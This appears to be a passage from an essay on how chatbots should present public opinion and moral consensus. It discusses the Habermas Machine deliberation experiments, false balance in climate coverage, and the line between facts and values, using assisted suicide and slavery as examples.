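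Newer models may do better, but the scores suggest that an answer can look balanced while leaving out many views that people hold. A user may then conclude that the missing views are rare or unreasonable, even if the chatbot never mentions a majority. The test measured whether people felt represented, but not whether reading a more pluralistic answer changed their perceived norms or tolerance.

### Building a statement from people's own opinions

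A chatbot could also ask a group of people what they think and write a statement they can accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built and tested such a system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

Participants in small groups first wrote their opinions on a social or political question. A language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and showed the group the winning statement. Participants criticized it, and the system used their criticisms to revise it.

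In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Groups were often less divided afterward. An analysis of the texts indicated that successful statements respected the majority's position but incorporated dissenting views. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

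Many of the same researchers had earlier tested whether the statements depended on what participants had written. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues secretly left out some group members' opinions. The excluded people were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. This is reassuring, because a system that wrote vague sentences acceptable to anyone would have satisfied them too.

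Users of the Habermas Machine can compare its consensus statement with what they wrote and reject it, whereas someone who reads that "most people" accept assisted suicide usually has nothing to check the claim against. But the machine's statement describes one small group, so anyone who wants to know what the country thinks would still need a survey.

A search for common ground can also hide disagreement. Suppose five people are divided on assisted suicide, but all want better care for the dying. They could all approve a statement about better care, and an outsider who read it might think they agreed about assisted suicide. Reporting the number of people on each side of that question would prevent this mistake.

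Agreement is also not the same as tolerance. The experiments measured what participants thought of the statements and how their opinions changed, which covers part of the third step of the chain. A group that converges has fewer dissenters, but its members could still treat the remaining ones badly. Taking part in a respectful process might make them kinder, and researchers could test this by asking participants to work with someone who had rejected the final statement.

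### When balance misleads

If chatbots avoid stating a consensus for fear of encouraging intolerance, they may hide real agreement. For example, almost everyone today condemns slavery. A chatbot that answered a question about slavery with equally long lists of arguments for and against it would misrepresent public opinion and make an indefensible view seem respectable.

Journalists have made a similar mistake with science. In *Balance as bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to the warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it. This made a well-supported scientific conclusion look like an even dispute. Koehler's experiments suggest that readers may get that impression even when an article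 correctly reports how many experts hold each view.

One answer to this objection is that a chatbot can describe disagreement accurately without giving each side equal space. It can report a 97% to 3% split in the same format as a 53% to 40% one. It would mislead users only if it gave numbers for divided questions but not for settled ones. Accurate reporting can still make a small minority feel isolated or look strange to others, but a chatbot can't prevent that without hiding how small the minority is.

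Developers can also make exceptions, as OpenAI does for slavery and genocide. This handles the clearest cases, but developers still have to decide where the exceptions end. A chatbot with too few exceptions will treat some cruelty as a matter of opinion, while one with too many will present the company's own views as beyond dispute. Moral consensus also changes. Abolitionists were once an unpopular minority, so the history of slavery is a reason both to state today's consensus plainly and to describe today's dissenters carefully.

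A chatbot can explain that slavery is wrong because it treats people as property and denies them control over their own lives. That reason was just as good when most people in some societies accepted slavery. Saying that most people think slavery is wrong accurately describes public opinion, but it is a poor explanation of why slavery is wrong.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2024 version of OpenAI's rules, one contributor objected that popular opinion seemed to determine how much attention a view received, and suggested that models separate factual claims from value judgments instead. For assisted suicide, researchers can study whether legalization leads disabled people to feel pressure to die. A chatbot should report that evidence as firmly as it deserves, without presenting it as evenly balanced when it isn't. Whether a doctor may help a patient die is a question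 of values even if everyone agrees on the evidence, so the chatbot can describe how opinion on it is divided. Facts and values can't always be separated cleanly, because people can disagree about what counts as pressure.

A loss of tolerance isn't always a harm. Someone who learns that almost nobody defends slavery, and then decides not to befriend a person who does, has become less socially tolerant but has arguably done nothing wrong. Wanting the government to silence that person would be harder to justify. The case for protecting social tolerance is much stronger on questions like assisted suicide, where four in ten Americans are in the minority and many of them have reasons that their opponents can respect.
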